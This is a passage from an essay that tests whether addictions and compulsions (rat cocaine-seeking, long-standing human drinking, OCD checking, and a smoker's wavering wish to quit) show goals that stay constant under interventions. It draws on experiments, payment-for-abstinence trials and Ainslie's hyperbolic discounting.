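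Rats also resist punishment when they are seeking food. In a parallel experiment, males sought food at an average of 79% of their usual rate on the fourth day of shocks, compared with 58% for cocaine. The males that resisted punishment for food were sensitive to devaluation, so a rat can also accept shocks in pursuit of a goal.

In *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?*, Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues (2017) prevented rats from forming a seeking habit. The rats had to solve a new puzzle every day to reach cocaine, using a wheel, a lever and a hole for the nose, so a fixed response would not have worked for long. After four weeks, the rats still showed signs of addiction, including continued use despite shocks, and a subset of them showed the strongest signs.

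Unlike the other shock experiments, the puzzle experiment provides evidence of plasticity. A rat that finds a new route to cocaine each day behaves much more like an agent with a goal than one that presses the same lever. But in the punishment test, the shock came with the dose, when the rat pressed a lever that never changed. *Taking* cocaine could therefore have become a habit, even though the puzzles kept *seeking* it flexible. The experiment shows that addiction-like behaviour does not need a seeking habit, but it does not show whether a goal made the rats put up with the shocks.

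Habits may also help explain why shock and alternative rewards produce such different results. Pelloux and colleagues suggest that offering a second reward can return a habitual rat to goal-directed control, and that the resistant minority cannot make this change. If they are right, offering an alternative may replace a drive that had no goal with one that has a goal, rather than only revealing the goal of an existing drive.

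### The verdict under each intervention set

A candidate goal has to fit the behaviour in every condition, so adding a condition can make a goal fail but can't undo an earlier failure. The verdicts below are on the goal of "cocaine before anything else" (or, for the companion, the drug on offer before anything else).

| What the experimenters change | What the rats do | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A signal warns of shock | All long-history rats are much less deterred than short-history rats | Largely passes |
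| Seeking brings shocks | About a fifth of long-history rats persist | Passes in that fifth |
| Seeking brings shocks, and sucrose is also available | A minority still persists | Passes in that minority |
| The rat can have saccharin or cocaine, but not both | 94% prefer saccharin, as do long-history rats in general | Fails in nearly all |
| The rat can have a companion or a drug, but not both | Rats choose the companion over heroin, methamphetamine or cocaine, but not over alcohol | Fails, except for alcohol |
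| Seeking brings shocks, and on another day the rat has already had enough cocaine | Resistant rats, on average, keep pressing in both cases | Fails on average, and a habit fits better |

A less demanding goal would fit the behavior better. If a resistant rat ranks cocaine below saccharin and company but above avoiding a mild shock, it would keep seeking cocaine under punishment and still choose saccharin or company over cocaine, without any change in what it wants. But no ranking explains why a rat would press as hard as ever for cocaine when it has already had enough. The best candidates for a cocaine-seeking subagent are therefore the few resistant rats that accepted shocks to get cocaine and pressed less once they had had enough.

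## People with long-standing addictions

The most obvious objection to the invariance test is that an entrenched addiction seems to pass it more easily than many of the things people care about. Suppose Marek has drunk heavily for twenty years. In that time he has moved to another city, changed jobs and lost touch with the friends he used to drink with. Vodka has doubled in price, he has lost his driving licence, and his wife has left him. He still drinks. When the nearest shop refused to serve him, he found another by the bus station, and when his sister began searching the kitchen, he moved the bottle to the cellar.

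Marek has also wanted to play the piano for years, and he would much rather be a man who plays than a man who drinks. In March he bought a keyboard and practised for nine days, then had a busy week at work and never went back to it. His drive to drink, by contrast, has shown both persistence and plasticity through changes of place, company, price and penalty. The test therefore seems to have detected the part of Marek that drinks but missed the part that wants to play the piano.

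One could accept this verdict, since a subagent need not be a part that Marek endorses. But the objection also assumes that addictions hold steady when incentives and circumstances change. Marek's history is poor evidence for that, because several changes came at once and nobody knows how much he would have drunk without them. An addiction also counts as long-standing only if the person has not yet quit, so picking people like Marek selects for persistence before the test begins.

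### Paying people to stay off a drug

Clinics have deliberately changed the incentives. In *contingency management*, patients regularly give a urine or breath sample and earn cash, a voucher or a chance at a prize for each sample that is free of the drug.

The payments often work while they last. *Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* reviews trials of people taking medication for opioid addiction, many of whom also used cocaine or other stimulants. Payment significantly increased abstinence from stimulants in 18 of 22 studies. About 76% of the paid patients did better than the average patient in the control groups, where 50% would mean no effect. In the stimulant trials, the maximum a patient could earn averaged about $14.51 a day. A guest editorial from the American Society of Addiction Medicine (2025) puts the benchmark for medium to large effects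 at about $128 a week.

Timing is one likely reason that such sums can do what the loss of a marriage could not. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, point out that the harms of human addiction, such as liver disease, often take months or years to appear, whereas a laboratory rat gets its shock at once. A voucher for today's clean sample is also prompt and certain. Marek has kept drinking despite many penalties, but most were late or uncertain when he picked up the glass, so they were weaker interventions than they look.

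What happens after the payments stop is less clear. The most recent general meta-analysis, *Financial incentives for substance abstinence* (Phillips-Chantelois, Sharrad and colleagues, 2025), pooled 39 randomised trials with 27,845 participants; 30 of the trials were about nicotine. *Incentives for smoking cessation* (Notley, Gentry and colleagues, 2025) pooled 39 trials on smoking alone, then repeated the analysis without the seven that were still paying people at the last follow-up. *Long-Term Efficacy of Contingency Management Treatment Based on Objective Indicators of Abstinence* (Ginley, Pfund and colleagues, 2021) covered 23 trials on illicit drugs and used only urine tests to measure abstinence up to a year after the last payment. *Contingency Management for Drug Use Disorders* (Pfund, Ginley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed five earlier meta-analyses and based its estimates on the two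 of better quality.

| | Drugs | Time of measurement | Effect of payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Chantelois and colleagues | mostly nicotine | latest follow-up | odds ratio 1.93 |
| Phillips-Chantelois and colleagues | mostly nicotine | 12 months or later | odds ratio 1.78 |
| Notley and colleagues | tobacco | six months or later, payments over | risk ratio 1.46 |
| Ginley and colleagues | stimulants, opioids or several drugs | up to a year after payments ended | odds ratio 1.22 |
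| Pfund and colleagues | illicit drugs | end of treatment | *d* = 0.54 |
| Pfund and colleagues | illicit drugs | follow-up | *d* = 0.08 |

An odds ratio multiplies the odds of abstinence, not its probability. If 10% of a group would abstain without payment, an odds ratio of 1.93 raises that to about 18%, and one of 1.22 raises it to about 12%. The difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations, is *d*. With *d* = 0.54, about 71% of paid patients do better than the average unpaid patient. With *d* = 0.08, the share is 53%, close to the 50% expected if payment had no effect.

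The effect seems to last reasonably well in smokers but fade badly in users of illicit drugs. This comparison is not quite fair to the drug trials, because nearly half of Ginley and colleagues' comparison groups received another structured or comprehensive therapy. Also, not every 12-month follow-up comes after the last payment. For stimulants, Phillips-Chantelois and colleagues had only two trials, and their 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 34.18 is compatible with payment causing harm or a very large benefit.

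The length of a scheme matters too. Ginley and colleagues examined 18 features and found only one, longer treatment, that improved later abstinence. *Impact of Continuing Care on Recovery From Substance Use Disorder* describes a trial in which people on methadone who also used cocaine stayed off cocaine for longer stretches under a 36-week scheme than under a 12-week one. In another trial, 12 weeks of payment for cocaine abstinence still showed a benefit over 18 months of follow-up. *What does a dollar mean to you?*, however, argues that the effects do not last, and proposes tying the money to something the patient values, such as zoo tickets for an outing with grandchildren.

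In the invariance test, an average change can hide many people whose behaviour stayed the same. Of every 1,000 smokers in Notley and colleagues' trials, about 108 had quit at the last follow-up with payment, compared with 71 without it. If payment put nobody off quitting, about 37 people quit because of it, and 892 were smoking at the last follow-up despite it.

Relapse after the last payment is also ambiguous. If Marek stayed sober for the twelve weeks he was paid and bought vodka in the thirteenth, he would have shown that drink does not come before everything else for him. But his return to vodka would count as persistence in Lee and McShea's sense. He may have had the goal of drinking all along, with the payments outweighing it for three months. Or he may have had no such goal, and the old cues may have triggered the old response once nothing competed with it.

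### Choosing between cocaine and money

Laboratory experiments can offer the drug and the money side by side. *Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation of Medial Prefrontal and Cingulate Cortices Reduces Cocaine Self-Administration* describes one such procedure. A volunteer first smokes a free 12 mg dose of cocaine to learn what that day's dose is like. Then, nine times in the session, the volunteer chooses between another dose and $5, and has to press a key an increasing number of times to get whichever they chose.

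In *The Impact of Disulfiram Treatment on the Reinforcing Effects of Cocaine*, 17 cocaine-dependent people who were not seeking treatment chose between money and intravenous infusions, which contained cocaine on some days and only salt water on others. They took more money when the infusion was salt water. *Evidence for Habitual and Goal-Directed Behavior Following Devaluation of Cocaine* cites several studies with the same pattern, in which people chose cocaine over money less often when the dose was smaller, and treats this as a sign of goal-directed action.

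These experiments show that people with an addiction weigh the drug against other things, but they are weaker evidence that anything else ever outweighs it, because money can buy drugs. A volunteer who takes $5 nine times leaves with $45, and may want cocaine that evening as much as ever. Grocery vouchers are therefore a better test than cash. The samples are also small, and the volunteers know that the session will soon be over, so they are forgoing the drug briefly rather than quitting.

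### People who quit

Coming home from Vietnam was a more drastic change for American soldiers than any payment. The sociologist Lee Robins and her colleagues interviewed about 900 enlisted men who had returned in September 1971. About a fifth said they had been addicted to narcotics in Vietnam. About half of those men used heroin again after their return, but only about one in eight became addicted again within three years.

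If the men's drive to use heroin had been invariant under a change of country, nearly all of them should have looked for a supply and kept using it. Half of them did find heroin, but most of that half did not become addicted again, which suggests that scarcity was not the main reason their addictions ended. But going home changed their company, danger, boredom and prospects all at once, so the result does not show which change mattered. The army also tested men before departure and delayed those who tested positive, which gave them a strong reason to stop. Most importantly, these were young men whose addictions were real but not long-standing, since they had used heroin for months, often by smoking it.

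Surveys of the general population include people with longer histories of addiction. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) used interviews with about 43,000 American adults and estimated that half of those who had ever been dependent on cocaine recovered within about five years of becoming dependent, compared with about 14 years for alcohol and about 26 for nicotine. Many people recover without treatment. Money, fear of arrest and parenthood all influence drug use.

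Such surveys depend on memory, and they miss people who have died of their addiction. Clinics have the opposite bias, because people who recover quickly on their own never turn up. Heinz and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 20% of alcohol-dependent patients stop or cut down heavily without professional help. The cause of a recovery is also hard to isolate outside an experiment. A man who stops drinking at 35 after the birth of a daughter may have acquired a competing goal, lost the old one, or stopped passing the bar on his way home.

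### Goal, habit or compulsion

Whether an addiction that survives all this should pass the test depends on what produces it. In *Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect*, Hogarth (2020) compares three theories. Hogarth's own theory is that people with an addiction pursue drugs as a goal, expecting unusually much from the drug and even more when they feel bad. The habit theory, developed by Barry Everitt, Trevor Robbins and others, is that repeated use turns drug seeking into a habit. The compulsion theory extends the habit theory and holds that the habit eventually becomes so rigid that even direct experience of a bad result no longer weakens it.

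The theories differ in what should happen after a drug loses its value.

| | Before the person has tried the devalued drug | After trying it | What the invariance test should conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong goal | seeking falls | seeking stays low | a goal, which may pass |
| Habit | seeking continues | seeking falls | no goal |
| Compulsion | seeking continues | seeking continues | no goal |

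As with the rats, the most constant behaviour would come from a drive without a goal.

Hogarth found 11 outcome-devaluation tests in human drug users. In one, young smokers chose between earning tobacco and chocolate, and chose tobacco less often after they had smoked as much as they wanted. Eight of the 11 results went against the habit theory. In the other three, the people who seemed habitual had also learned less about how the task worked, and Hogarth suspects that they were not engaged with it. Another kind of task measures whether people plan two steps ahead or repeat whatever was rewarded last time. Four of nine such tests supported the habit theory.

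This case is weaker than it looks, because only three of the 11 tests devalued a drug. All three devalued tobacco and tested young adult smokers. The others devalued snacks, soft drinks, points or the avoidance of a shock or an unpleasant noise. They are evidence about whether drug users are prone to habits in general, but a person can choose sensibly between crisps and water and still drink alcohol out of habit.

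Hogarth also cites evidence that addicted people are not unusually insensitive to costs. In a study of 127 student drinkers, those with more symptoms of alcohol use disorder chose alcohol over food more often. But a larger food reward, or a delay before the alcohol, reduced their alcohol choices about as much as it reduced other students', as one would expect if they wanted alcohol more but responded to costs normally. In another study, however, imagining duties the next day deterred students with a family history of alcoholism from drinking less than it deterred other students.

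Heinz and colleagues reject the compulsion theory for humans but keep a role for habits, which in their view differ from goal-directed actions only by degree. They cite a study in which habitual decision-making predicted relapse after detoxification, but only in patients who expected a lot from alcohol. The result fits neither pure habit, which should not depend on expectations, nor purely goal-directed behavior, which should not depend on habit.

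Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, replies that a delayed penalty still counts because patients only need to know about the harm, and most know and continue anyway. Ersche also objects that Hogarth's review compared studies qualitatively instead of pooling them, and cites several studies that link stronger habits with more severe addiction. But Ersche accepts that drug use may remain goal-directed on unpredictable occasions, even if it may become a habit in a stable setting.

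Ersche defines compulsion as continued action that no longer suits its context. In *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (2025), Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues reply that this definition is too broad because it would also cover behaviour in bipolar and psychotic disorders. They describe habitual drug use as a bias towards seeking the drug in certain circumstances, such as under stress, without any general loss of goal-directed choice.

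The two sides now disagree less than their titles suggest, and both positions make the invariance test harder to apply to a whole addiction. Marek's search for a new shop shows plasticity that a fixed response to a cue cannot explain, but he may drink his third glass in the usual chair without any goal. If so, his seeking could pass the test while his drinking fails it, and "Marek's addiction" would be the wrong unit to test. And if habits and goals differ only by degree, there is no clear boundary around the drives that the test should exclude.

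### Goals that come and go with mood

Hogarth's theory is the most favourable to the idea of a drug-seeking agent because it gives the addiction a real goal, but it makes the strength of that goal depend on how the person feels. In an experiment Hogarth describes, smokers learned to earn tobacco and food and then smoked until they had had enough. The researchers put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one. The good-mood group chose tobacco less often than before, as expected if smoking had satisfied their goal. Those in the other group whose mood worsened chose it more often, although they had just smoked.

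If Marek drinks mainly when he is miserable, and has been miserable for most of twenty years, his drive to drink will look invariant because nobody has changed the mood it depends on. He moved house, but he was still miserable. If someone relieved his misery, he would drink less, which would rule out "alcohol, whatever else happens" as his goal.

A more general goal might survive. Marek could contain a relief-seeker that has found nothing as reliable as vodka, much as the quiet-seeker in Anna used the balcony until the bedroom was open. If his misery lifts, or he gets other relief that works as fast, a relief-seeker should lose interest in vodka, whereas an alcohol-seeker should go on looking for it. The relief-seeker would be the better candidate for a subagent, but it would not be an addicted one, because it has no attachment to alcohol.

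Low mood increases drug seeking most clearly in people who say they drink or smoke to cope, or who have symptoms of depression or anxiety. Hogarth reports that many studies found no link between this effect and the severity of dependence. Changing someone's mood may also change the goal directly, as the wine may have changed Anna's wish for quiet, so a fall in drinking alone would not show that relief had been the goal.

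### Addicted and ordinary desire

Some philosophers think the contrast between Marek's two wishes is misleading. Dill and Holton (2014) argue in *The addict in us all* that addictive desires are of the same kind as many ordinary ones but differ in origin and strength. They rely on a theory by the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge that a system in the brain creates desires for whatever has been rewarding in the past. Dopamine, a chemical messenger, sets up a lasting disposition to want the thing, and cues associated with that thing later activate the desire. The dopamine signal is normally in proportion to the reward, but addictive drugs boost it artificially, so the desire can grow out of all proportion to the pleasure.

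Addictive desires do not depend on beliefs about what is worth having. Marek can know that vodka is ruining him and still want it when he sees the bottle. But people also want another handful of crisps when they know they won't enjoy it and may feel sick. If a desire passes the test just by persisting despite new information, the desire for crisps passes too, and almost everyone would count as having subagents.

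Dill and Holton also hold that the strength of a person's desires doesn't determine what the person does, because self-control can favour one desire over another. In the payment trials, a patient who earns a voucher by staying off cocaine may still want the drug throughout, and use the voucher as a reason to resist. In that case, payment changed the person's behaviour but not the drive. The trials refute the idea that addicted people cannot help taking drugs, but a subagent that wants the drug could still exist without determining what the person does.

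The same defence applies to Marek's wish to play the piano. If his drive to drink can survive twelve sober weeks because a stronger incentive outweighed it, his wish to play can survive a busy week at work for the same reason. He might still stop to listen outside a music school or look up the price of lessons. A supporter of the test can't treat the sober weeks as an interruption of one drive and the busy week as the end of the other. If only behaviour counts, many addictions also fail the test when people are paid to abstain. If a dormant goal counts, the wish to play may pass, but the observer needs some evidence of it from the weeks in which Marek didn't act on it.

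### Which addictions pass

Many long-standing addictions pass the test when the interventions are a new address, higher prices and delayed penalties, though partly because people who quit are no longer in the group. When the interventions also include prompt payment for abstinence, the goal of "the drug before anything else" fails the test in many patients for as long as the payments last. It passes in those who refuse the money, provided they understood the offer and it was large enough to matter.

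Addictions that are recent and tied to one setting, like those of most of the soldiers, fail the test when the setting changes. An addiction that depends on misery fails when the misery ends, even if it has persisted through every other change. Drug use that continues regardless of what the drug is worth fails for a different reason, because it has no goal to keep constant.

The best human candidate for a drug-seeking subagent is therefore a person who finds new ways to get the drug in new places, wants it in good moods as well as bad, turns down prompt and sizeable rewards for abstaining, and yet seeks the drug less once it has lost its value. None of these studies tested the same people under all of these changes, so the number of such people is unknown. Marek might be one of them, but his twenty years of drinking do not show that he is.

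## Compulsive avoidance in obsessive-compulsive disorder

Marek presumably enjoyed vodka once, but people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) often repeat acts that give them no pleasure and that they would like to stop. Distressing thoughts, called obsessions, keep intruding, and the person feels driven to perform compulsions such as washing, checking or putting things in order. OCD affects about 3% of people (Fineberg, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues, 2017, *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders*).

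Suppose Ines goes back to the kitchen six times every morning to check that the gas is off. One day a fitter caps the pipe while she watches, but leaves the cooker in place. The next morning she still touches the knobs six times. Her behaviour has persisted, but it is unclear whether any goal has. If she touches the knobs merely because she is about to leave the house, she has a habit, and the drive to check should fail the invariance test. If she wants to leave with an easy mind, and touching the knobs still reassures her, the drive may pass.

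Psychologists have a theory for each possibility. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* explains that cognitive-behavioural theories hold that a compulsion serves a goal, such as avoiding harm, while the habit theory holds that it serves none. According to *A trans-diagnostic perspective on obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the habit theory also implies that obsessive thoughts result from the compulsive urge, which reverses the usual order of events. On this theory, Ines would worry about gas because she feels driven to check.

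### The disconnected electrode

One experiment recreates the capped pipe with electric shocks. The participant wears electrodes on both wrists, and the shocks are unpleasant but not painful.

1. One signal on a screen warns of a shock to the left wrist, another warns of a shock to the right, and a third means that no shock is coming.
2. The participant can cancel a shock by pressing a foot pedal on the same side in time. Anyone who misses the moment gets the shock.
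3. After many repetitions, the experimenter disconnects the electrode on one wrist and tells the participant that this wrist can no longer receive shocks.
4. The signals appear again, but the experimenter delivers no more shocks on either side.

This is outcome devaluation with a shock in place of food. The participant still has a reason to press for the connected side, but no longer has one for the other side.

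*Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Gillan, Morein-Zamir and colleagues, 2014) tested 25 patients and 25 controls, first after three training trials per signal and again after 30 more. After the brief training, both groups could hold back the unnecessary presses. After the long training, patients pressed for the disconnected side more than controls did. Yet the groups were equally good at saying which signal went with which shock, reported similar expectations of being shocked, and had similar skin conductance, a measure of bodily arousal.

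The same laboratory then trained 37 new patients and 33 controls in a brain scanner, with 40 trials per signal. *Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that patients again pressed more than controls for the disconnected side, and also for the connected side, though by a smaller margin. But 22 of the 37 patients never pressed for the disconnected side, which is how someone who wanted to avoid shocks would behave. The researchers counted the other 15 as having a habit, for which a single press was enough.

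An earlier experiment, reported in *Disruption in the Balance Between Goal-Directed Behavior and Habit Learning* (Gillan, Papmeyer and colleagues, 2011), found a similar difference without shocks. In it, 21 patients and 30 controls learned which of two keys opened each of several boxes on a screen. The boxes contained pictures of fruit that were worth points. Later, some of the fruits became worthless, and participants lost a point if they pressed a key for a box containing one. Twenty people from each group took this final test, with one second to respond to each box. Patients pressed for 64% of the boxes with worthless fruit, compared with 40% for controls, although the two groups pressed about equally often for valuable fruit. Patients with more severe symptoms pressed for worthless fruit more often. But patients had also learned less about which fruit was in which box, so some may not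 have realised they were pressing for a worthless one.

### Naming the goal

The verdict on the patients who kept pressing depends on which goal the observer wrote down before the electrode came off.

| Candidate goal | Prediction for the disconnected side | Verdict on patients who keep pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid this shock | Pressing stops | The goal fails |
| Feel safe | Pressing continues if the signal still makes the person uneasy | The goal survives if they were uneasy |
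| Be rid of the urge to press | Pressing continues while the urge does | The goal survives |
| None (habit) | Pressing continues whatever the person wants | Habit fits |

If the goal is "avoid this shock", the 15 patients who kept pressing after it no longer applied fail the test, while the 22 who stopped behaved consistently with it. If the goal is "feel safe" or "be rid of the urge", the same 15 patients may have pursued one goal throughout, in which case their compulsive pressing passes.

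The evidence for "feel safe" is mixed. Patients in the 2014 experiment did not expect more shocks than controls did, which counts against it. In the scanner experiment, however, those who kept pressing showed less difference in skin conductance between the connected, disconnected and safe signals than those who stopped, so they may still have been uneasy about a signal they knew was harmless. The researchers think this was more likely a consequence of habitual pressing than its cause.

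The goal of relieving an urge fits the results better. Patients reported a stronger urge to press for the disconnected side than controls did, and the correlation between urge and number of presses was 0.67. But a habit can also come with an urge, so the habit account predicts this correlation too. The relief account may also just redescribe the behavior, since "be rid of the urge to press" is hardly a goal if only pressing can achieve it.

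The relief account therefore needs a prediction of its own. Suppose Ines's husband photographs the closed knobs, and looking at the photograph calms her as much as touching them does. If she sometimes looks at the photograph and leaves without touching the knobs, she was after relief. If she looks at it, feels calm and touches the knobs anyway, habit is the better explanation. The electrode experiments gave participants no such alternative.

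Some people may simply have pressed just in case. Pressing the pedal carried no penalty, and even healthy participants may not have been sure that the electrode no longer delivered shocks. In a later version of the task, students rated their confidence that the signal no longer meant a shock at about 85 out of 100. Someone with a little doubt and a strong wish to avoid shocks has a reason to press, so the goal "avoid this shock" might still explain the presses. The fruit game is less open to this explanation because participants lost a point for an unnecessary press.

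*Failure Modes of the Will*, an editorial on the scanner experiment, considers whether harmful goals could explain the persistent pressing, but finds this hard to reconcile with the fact that patients understood the task as well as controls did. This is a good objection if the supposed goal is to avoid a shock, but a much weaker one if the goal is relief, since a person can know that the electrode is off and still want the urge to stop.

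### Does repetition create the habit?

The simplest form of the habit theory holds that patients keep pressing because repetition has turned the response into a habit. Enough repetition should then have the same effect on healthy people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five attempts to produce this effect. Gillan, who had helped to develop the theory, was one of the researchers.

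| Healthy participants | Amount of training compared, per signal | What a response achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 2 or 33 trials | Prevented a shock |
| 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials | Prevented a loud noise |
| 43 | 32 and 160 trials | Earned points |
| 64 | 12 or 72 blocks of trials | Earned snacks |
| 51 | 16 or 96 blocks of trials | Earned snacks |

Longer training did not reliably make people less sensitive to devaluation in any of the five experiments. In the shock experiment, responses for the disconnected side fell by about three-quarters, while those for the connected side hardly changed. The noise experiment came closest to an effect, because people with 48 trials seemed to adjust less than people with four, but those with 96 trials showed no such deficit. *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training as a potential mechanism* (Franke, Melzig and Benke, 2024) reported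 a similar result. The researchers gave 24 healthy people 30 trials per signal, then disconnected one electrode in plain view, and only one person kept pressing.

These failures don't rule out habits that take longer to form. De Wit and colleagues mention a diary study in which people needed 66 days on average to form a new habit. The patients who played the fruit game had been ill for about 18 years on average, far longer than any laboratory could train a volunteer.

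de Wit and colleagues suggest that long training may give patients and controls equally strong habits, which only the controls can override. The patients' problem would then be weak goal-directed control. The brain scans fit this suggestion. Patients who kept pressing had unusually high activity in the caudate, a region that supports goal-directed action, but not in the putamen, which supports habits. *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* likewise locates the basic problem in how patients learn or use the connection between an action and its outcome.

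Weak control and strong habit are different explanations of a compulsion, but under both the compulsion has no goal. If Ines touches the knobs because she can't override an old response, touching them still serves no purpose. *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* treats the two explanations as compatible, since weak goal-directed control may leave a person more dependent on habit. The five failures are therefore evidence against one theory of how compulsions arise, but they aren't evidence that compulsions still have a goal.

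### Reward, loss and anxiety

*Motivation and value influences in the relative balance* compared 48 people with OCD and 96 volunteers on a two-step planning task like those used with drug users. People with OCD relied more on habitual learning when they could win money, but not when they could lose it. If compulsions are habits of avoidance, one might have expected the reverse. The paper suggests that the shock results could differ because a shock may be more physically motivating than a small loss, and because the money task measures an early stage of learning, before long training.

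Anxiety could also explain the persistent pressing, since an anxious person might press as a precaution. Roberts, Apergis-Schoute and colleagues (2022), in *Threat reversal learning and avoidance habits in generalised anxiety disorder*, used the electrode task to study people who worry excessively but do not have OCD. Nine of 28 patients and five of 27 controls kept pressing for the disconnected side. This difference was not significant, and the average number of presses was similar in the two groups. Roberts and colleagues conclude that anxiety alone is unlikely to account for the results in OCD.

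That conclusion is less secure than it sounds. About a third of the anxious patients kept pressing, compared with 41% of the OCD patients in the scanner experiment, and nobody tested the two groups side by side. One participant explained that it was "safer to make sure", which describes a precaution and not a habit, while others called their presses mistakes. Pressing for a dead electrode can evidently serve a goal in one person and be a slip in another.

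A larger online experiment does link persistence with distress. Sallie, Casero and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping affective pathways to compulsion*, had 443 adults press keys to prevent a scream or the sound of metal scraping slate, then turned one sound down to 15% of its volume. People who kept responding to the signal for the quieter sound reported stronger urges and somewhat more anxiety and depression. Those symptoms statistically accounted for the link between persistence and every kind of compulsive behaviour measured, including drinking, gambling and obsessive-compulsive symptoms.

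This pattern would appear if people were seeking relief from distress, but it would also appear if habitual avoidance made people miserable, as Sallie and colleagues propose. The participants were not psychiatric patients, and the associations were small. The devaluation was also weaker than disconnecting an electrode, because someone might reasonably want to prevent even a quiet scream.

### What patients say their compulsions are for

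Many patients say that their compulsions do not achieve their apparent purpose. *Obsessive‐compulsive disorder* describes people who know that washing their hands again makes no sense as hygiene, yet cannot stop, even when their hands bleed. *Opening new vistas on obsessive-compulsive disorder with the observing response task* cites a laboratory finding that patients failed to adjust their behavior when an action became less effective at producing its outcome, even though they said they had noticed the change.

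A compulsion that doesn't improve hygiene may still give the person something they want. Fineberg and colleagues report that some patients, especially those who order and arrange things, act to end a feeling that something is "not just right". For them, "prevent harm" would be the wrong candidate goal, and a drive might fail the test under that description but pass under a better one. Defenders of the habit theory reply that the urge itself produces this feeling, as it does obsessions.

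A patient's account of the aim can at least suggest what to vary. Suppose a man says he lines up the books on a shelf because a crooked row feels wrong. If he is content when his daughter has already straightened them, he cares about the straight row, or at least the feeling it gives him. If he still has to take the books down and line them up himself, a straight row was not his aim. He might be seeking relief that only his own movements bring, but to support that explanation, someone would have to show that he stops once he feels relieved.

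### Whether treatment changes the aim

In exposure with response prevention, a therapist helps the patient face what triggers a compulsion without acting on the compulsion. Ines might stand beside the cooker, feel the urge to touch the knobs, and leave the house without touching them. This often works, but Rodriguez Romaguera and Quirk (2017) report that about 40% of patients do not benefit or drop out, and that researchers know little about how the treatment reduces compulsions.

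If Ines stops checking, her aim may be unchanged. She may still want peace of mind, but have learned that the unease fades by itself. Or she may have stopped touching the knobs and started phoning her husband at work to ask about the gas. In that case she is pursuing the same aim by a new means, and a therapist who counted only her trips to the kitchen would record a success. If she never had an aim, the treatment may have weakened the link between leaving the house and reaching for the cooker.

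Measuring fear as well as behaviour would help separate these cases. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* points out that avoidance sometimes continues after the fear has gone, perhaps because it has become a habit. When fear and avoidance both continue, the person or animal may still be trying to escape a threat.

An experiment on rats shows how hard it can be to distinguish a habit from an attempt to avoid harm. In *Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model*, rats learned over either 8 or 20 days to avoid a shock that followed a tone. The researchers then played the tone without shocks while blocking the rats' means of avoidance, much as a therapist prevents a compulsion. When the rats could avoid again, 37% of those with 8 days of training kept doing so, compared with 75% of those with 20 days. The extra practice may have strengthened a habit, but the rats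 with longer training were also more anxious and had been slower to lose their fear of the tone, so many of them may still have been trying to avoid a shock. A longer course of treatment prevented the harmful effects of the extra training.

These measurements still don't show what a recovered patient wants. To find out whether Ines's aim has changed, someone would have to see what she does about a worry the treatment didn't address, such as whether she has left the iron on.

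## A smoker who wants to quit

Ines wants to stop checking even while she is touching the knobs. A smoker's wish to quit is often less steady. Suppose Petra sincerely decides every Sunday evening not to smoke that week. On Monday morning a colleague opens a packet of cigarettes outside the office, and for a few minutes Petra would rather smoke. By lunchtime she wants to quit again, although she has learned nothing new about cigarettes since Sunday.

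Petra may contain a part that wants to smoke and a part that wants to quit, which take turns controlling what she does. Or she may be a single agent who gives too much weight to immediate rewards. Even when both accounts are stated precisely, they can predict all the same choices.

### A population of interests

The psychiatrist George Ainslie has developed the first account furthest. Ainslie (2009), in *Pleasure and Aversion*, describes a person as "a population of reward-seeking processes" that compete. Picoeconomics, Ainslie's online overview of the theory, calls these processes *interests*, as in "the coal interest" in politics. An interest is whatever a person has learned to do to get a particular reward, and a reward is anything that makes the behaviour before it more likely to recur, whether or not it is pleasant. Petra's smoking interest might include standing near colleagues who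 smoke and thinking that one won't hurt. Her quitting interest might include booking a meeting for half past ten. Petra acts on whichever interest offers more expected reward at that moment, and nothing in her stands above the two to choose between them.

An interest can survive even if it loses most of the time. Ainslie (2017) holds that short-range and long-range interests can coexist indefinitely, as long as each sometimes gets its reward.

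Ainslie ranks temporary preferences by how long they last:

| | Length of cycle | Time until the person sees a problem | How it feels | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pains | fractions of a second | fractions of a second | given in to but not wanted | physical pain, panic |
| Itches | seconds | minutes | wanted but not liked | tics, obsessions |
| Addictions | hours to days | years | liked but not approved of | substance abuse |
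| Compulsions | months to years | decades | approved of but not wished for | workaholism, miserliness |

"Compulsion" here means excessive self-control, so Ines's checking would count as an itch. Pain is the most speculative entry. Ainslie suggests that paying attention to pain brings a very brief, intense reward followed by a longer period without reward, and that the two alternate too fast for anyone to notice.

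The same activity can appear in more than one row. Petra's first cigarette of the day belongs with the addictions, because she enjoys it and regrets it later. If she has just smoked three, she may light a fourth that she knows she won't enjoy, because the packet is on the table. She would not walk downstairs to get it, and however near or far off it is, she would rather it weren't available. This fourth cigarette is closer to an itch than an addiction, so "the wish to smoke" may cover two interests with different time spans.

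### How a preference flips

The turn-taking follows from the way people discount delayed rewards. A bank discounts *exponentially*, taking off the same percentage for each day of delay. In experiments, according to Ainslie (2010), in *The Core Process in Addictions and Other Impulses*, the choices of people and animals fit a *hyperbola* better:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 when delay is in days, and Petra can have either 50 units of reward on day 10 or 100 units on day 15. The 50 is the pleasure of a cigarette, and the 100 is some later benefit of having refused it.

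| Today is | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50/11 = 4.5 | 100/16 = 6.3 | the larger reward |
| Day 6 | 50/5 = 10 | 100/10 = 10 | neither |
| Day 8 | 50/3 = 16.7 | 100/8 = 12.5 | the smaller reward |
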